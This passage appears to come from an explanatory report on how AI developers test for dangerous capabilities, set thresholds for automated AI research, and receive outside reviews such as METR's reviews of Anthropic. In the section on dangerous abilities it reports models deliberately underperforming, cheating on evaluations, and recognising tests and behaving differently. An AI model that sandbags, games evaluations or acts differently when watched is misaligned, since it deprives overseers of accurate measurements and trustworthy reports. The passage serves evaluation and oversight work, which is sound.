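The 63% figure also depends on the number of dangerous proposals, and nobody knows how common they are. A developer would reach a hundred of them after about a thousand proposals if one in ten is dangerous, but only after about a million if one in ten thousand is. A second test with its own 1% error rate would cut the 63% to about 1% if the two tests make independent mistakes, but it would help little if both tend to miss the same dangerous changes.

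Gong and colleagues describe two more ways checks can fail. If developers retrain an automated judge on outputs it approved earlier, its blind spots may grow. Safety can also erode across updates that each look acceptable. Suppose a developer allows each update to lower the rate at which a model refuses harmful requests by up to two percentage points. Ten updates that each lower it by one point will all pass, but together they will lower it by ten. Comparing each version with the original, as well as with the version it was built from, would catch this.

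### Testing for dangerous abilities

Developers test for a dangerous ability by giving a model safe tasks that require that ability, such as breaking into a mock computer network or speeding up a small training program. They give the model suitable tools, run each task several times and compare the results with those of human experts. In red-teaming, specialists also try to get the model to give harmful help through conversation.

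A model that succeeds at a test has the ability, but one that fails may have it too, if the instructions were unclear, the tools were poor or the testers stopped too soon. If a model succeeds at a task once in a thousand attempts, testers who make a hundred attempts have only about a 10% chance of seeing a success, while users who make ten thousand can expect ten. Careful testers fine-tune the model for the task, improve its scaffold and allow retries, because somebody may do the same after release.

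A model can also deliberately perform below its ability. METR checked for this when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), another AI reviewed GPT-5's written reasoning, which helped METR conclude that deliberate underperformance was unlikely. The review also found many cases of cheating. In addition, OpenAI answered a checklist of questions to help METR judge whether METR's measurements were misleading. Reviewing written reasoning becomes less reliable as the reasoning gets harder to monitor, as OpenAI reported of GPT-6 Astra, and the checklist relies on the company answering truthfully.

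Models sometimes recognise a test from its artificial details and behave differently, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 probably did in the blackmail scenario. Testers can make their scenarios more like real work, or study records of real use. Neither removes the problem, since real use gives models few opportunities for the rarest and worst behaviour.

Tests also become less useful as models improve. An easy task can rule out a dangerous ability only while models fail it, and harder tasks take longer to write and to try out on human experts. In November, METR's staff reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure as they improved.

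### Where the companies draw the line

Even a perfect measurement needs a danger threshold to compare it with. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have thresholds for AI research, but they define them differently. The entries below come from Anthropic's policy of July 2026, OpenAI's framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025. Later editions may change the last two.

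| Threshold | Defined by ability | Defined by pace |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost | Two years of normal progress in one year, with AI plausibly causing a substantial part of the speed-up |
| OpenAI, "High" | The model helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would | None |
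| OpenAI, "Critical" | An AI agent does research better than human scientists | A generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months |
| Google DeepMind | A model could fully automate any Google team that works on improving AI, at similar cost | AI has substantially sped up progress compared with historical rates |

Anthropic and Google DeepMind treat ability and pace as separate ways to reach a threshold, and so does OpenAI at its "Critical" level. A company that had doubled its pace would meet Anthropic's threshold but fall far short of the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's "Critical" threshold. Google DeepMind gives no number, so its own staff must decide what "substantially" means. OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra reached "High" is therefore weak evidence of where the model would stand under the other two policies.

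The wording of the thresholds has changed more than the concern behind them. According to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, OpenAI's first framework, in 2023, already warned of a burst of gains too fast for people to anticipate. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) quotes Google DeepMind on the risk that people could misuse such models to obtain or spread other powerful models unsafely.

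Companies can also change their thresholds. In March 2025, Anthropic planned new protections for a model that could fully automate an entry-level researcher's job, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*. To meet the ability threshold in its current policy, a model must be able to replace the whole research staff.

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defends commitments that start out vague and change often. He argues that mature risk management could take decades to develop, so companies should try early versions, notice the problems and revise. He suggests that critics look at how often companies revise their policies and whether they settle the questions they leave open. This approach seems right for the early years of a policy, but less so when a company is close to a threshold it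 has set, because it then has a strong commercial reason to change the threshold.

Clymer and colleagues propose a threshold that is easier to apply. They consider most of a company's research automated once losing its AI agents would hurt software research more than laying off half the researchers and engineers. If output were proportional to staff, a company would pass this point when AI more than doubled its staff's productivity. Anthropic's staff report much larger gains, though METR distrusts their estimates. Clymer and colleagues' second threshold is much higher. It requires that AI agents, with limited computing power and help from only a few people, could quickly gain the ability to kill tens of millions of people.

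### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

A company that judges its own models against its own thresholds needs someone else to check its reasoning. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, starting by October 2025 with its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR concluded in May that the report did not adequately support this. It criticized the weak staff survey and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it, which is close to what METR found in the autumn.

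METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. This is a fragile basis for safety, because some of the outside evidence dates from after the release. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that Anthropic's case relied substantially on unpublished evidence, such as internal test suites.

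METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, covers the August report. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to KSL, METR said that the public report "overall understates" how much progress was speeding up. METR and Anthropic disagreed less about the threshold itself. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed it by July.

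The terms of the reviews limit what they can establish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. But if no critical review appears, readers cannot tell whether there was nothing to criticise or whether Anthropic vetoed one, unless METR is free to disclose a veto.

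### Has Anthropic crossed its threshold?

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) compared METR's estimate that the pace had doubled with Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company appeared to have already passed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its assessment of Anthropic and did not see the full version.

Her reading is reasonable, but it depends on the baseline. Anthropic's policy compares the current pace with two baselines: the fastest progress the company has sustained without much help from AI, and the progress it would expect now without that help. METR warns that its own comparison period may have been unusually slow, which would overstate the speedup against the first baseline. The second baseline is stricter still, and on METR's central figures Anthropic's pace is only about 1.7 times what it would be without AI.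 METR's estimates are uncertain enough that the company could be on either side of the threshold on both comparisons.

On 2 November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, states that this model had not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, Anthropic declared the threshold met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The statements of 9 and 10 November are consistent because the policy covers a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects.

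Acting on a forecast makes sense when the measurements arrive late, but it makes the decision harder to check. As Zinner points out, Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them or when. The declaration confirms that the company takes the prospect seriously, but adds little evidence about how fast it is moving now.

Meeting the threshold is supposed to lead to stronger safeguards. Anthropic's policy includes plans for ambitious security research, systematic checks for misalignment, and internal testing meant to find more ways around a model's safeguards than outside bug hunters do. Anthropic also recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, but says it cannot commit to them on its own. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* reports that Anthropic's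 founders accepted, in a letter to investors, that safe development might require slowing the growth of AI's abilities.

### Progress between tests

A warning is useful only if it comes early enough for people to respond. Developers can allow for this by setting the warning level below the dangerous one by at least

fastest likely pace × (time between tests + time needed to respond)

Suppose that models gain 10 points a year on some index, the developer tests every six months, and new safeguards take three months. The gap between the threshold that triggers safeguards and the dangerous level must then be at least 7.5 points. If the pace doubles, the gap must be at least 15 points. Testing every three months would reduce that to 10, but more frequent testing can't reduce it below 5 unless the developer also adds safeguards faster. A jump in ability could exceed any such gap, because the fastest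 likely pace would be unknown.

Testing also takes time. A six-week evaluation fits easily if a new model arrives every six months, but if one arrives every two months, the evaluation takes up most of the interval, and the new model may already be helping to build the next one. Rodriguez argues in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that each round of AI-assisted research at Anthropic could leave less time to verify the model it produced.

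Governments may learn even later. Clymer and colleagues noted in 2025 that the British and American AI institutes tested models only before public release and could not track the models that companies used internally. They recommended that internal models be tested continuously and that companies quickly tell their home governments about any catastrophic risk. Internal models provided much of METR's evidence for a lasting speed-up at Anthropic.

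Soon after its shares went on sale, Anthropic announced measures to give its testers more time. Amodei said that a six-week delay in development would run until January, and that he would extend it if the company had not made enough progress on safety by then. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA* reports that he did not tie the decision to any incident, and that more than 100 further employees would move to safety work. According to The Geek's *Создатели Claude отложили обучение новой нейросети из-за опасений за безопасность*, the delay applies to training the company's next flagship model. Anthropic is also trying out a ban on using a new frontier model for research into more capable AI during its first 14 days, with an exception for safety research.

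The 14-day rule directly addresses the shrinking interval by guaranteeing some time for testing before a model can influence its successor. Two weeks is a short time to find a fault that appears only in long use, such as the customer-service agent's collapse after 60 rounds of good behaviour. Older models can also keep speeding up the research in the meantime, and the rule does not bind Anthropic's competitors.
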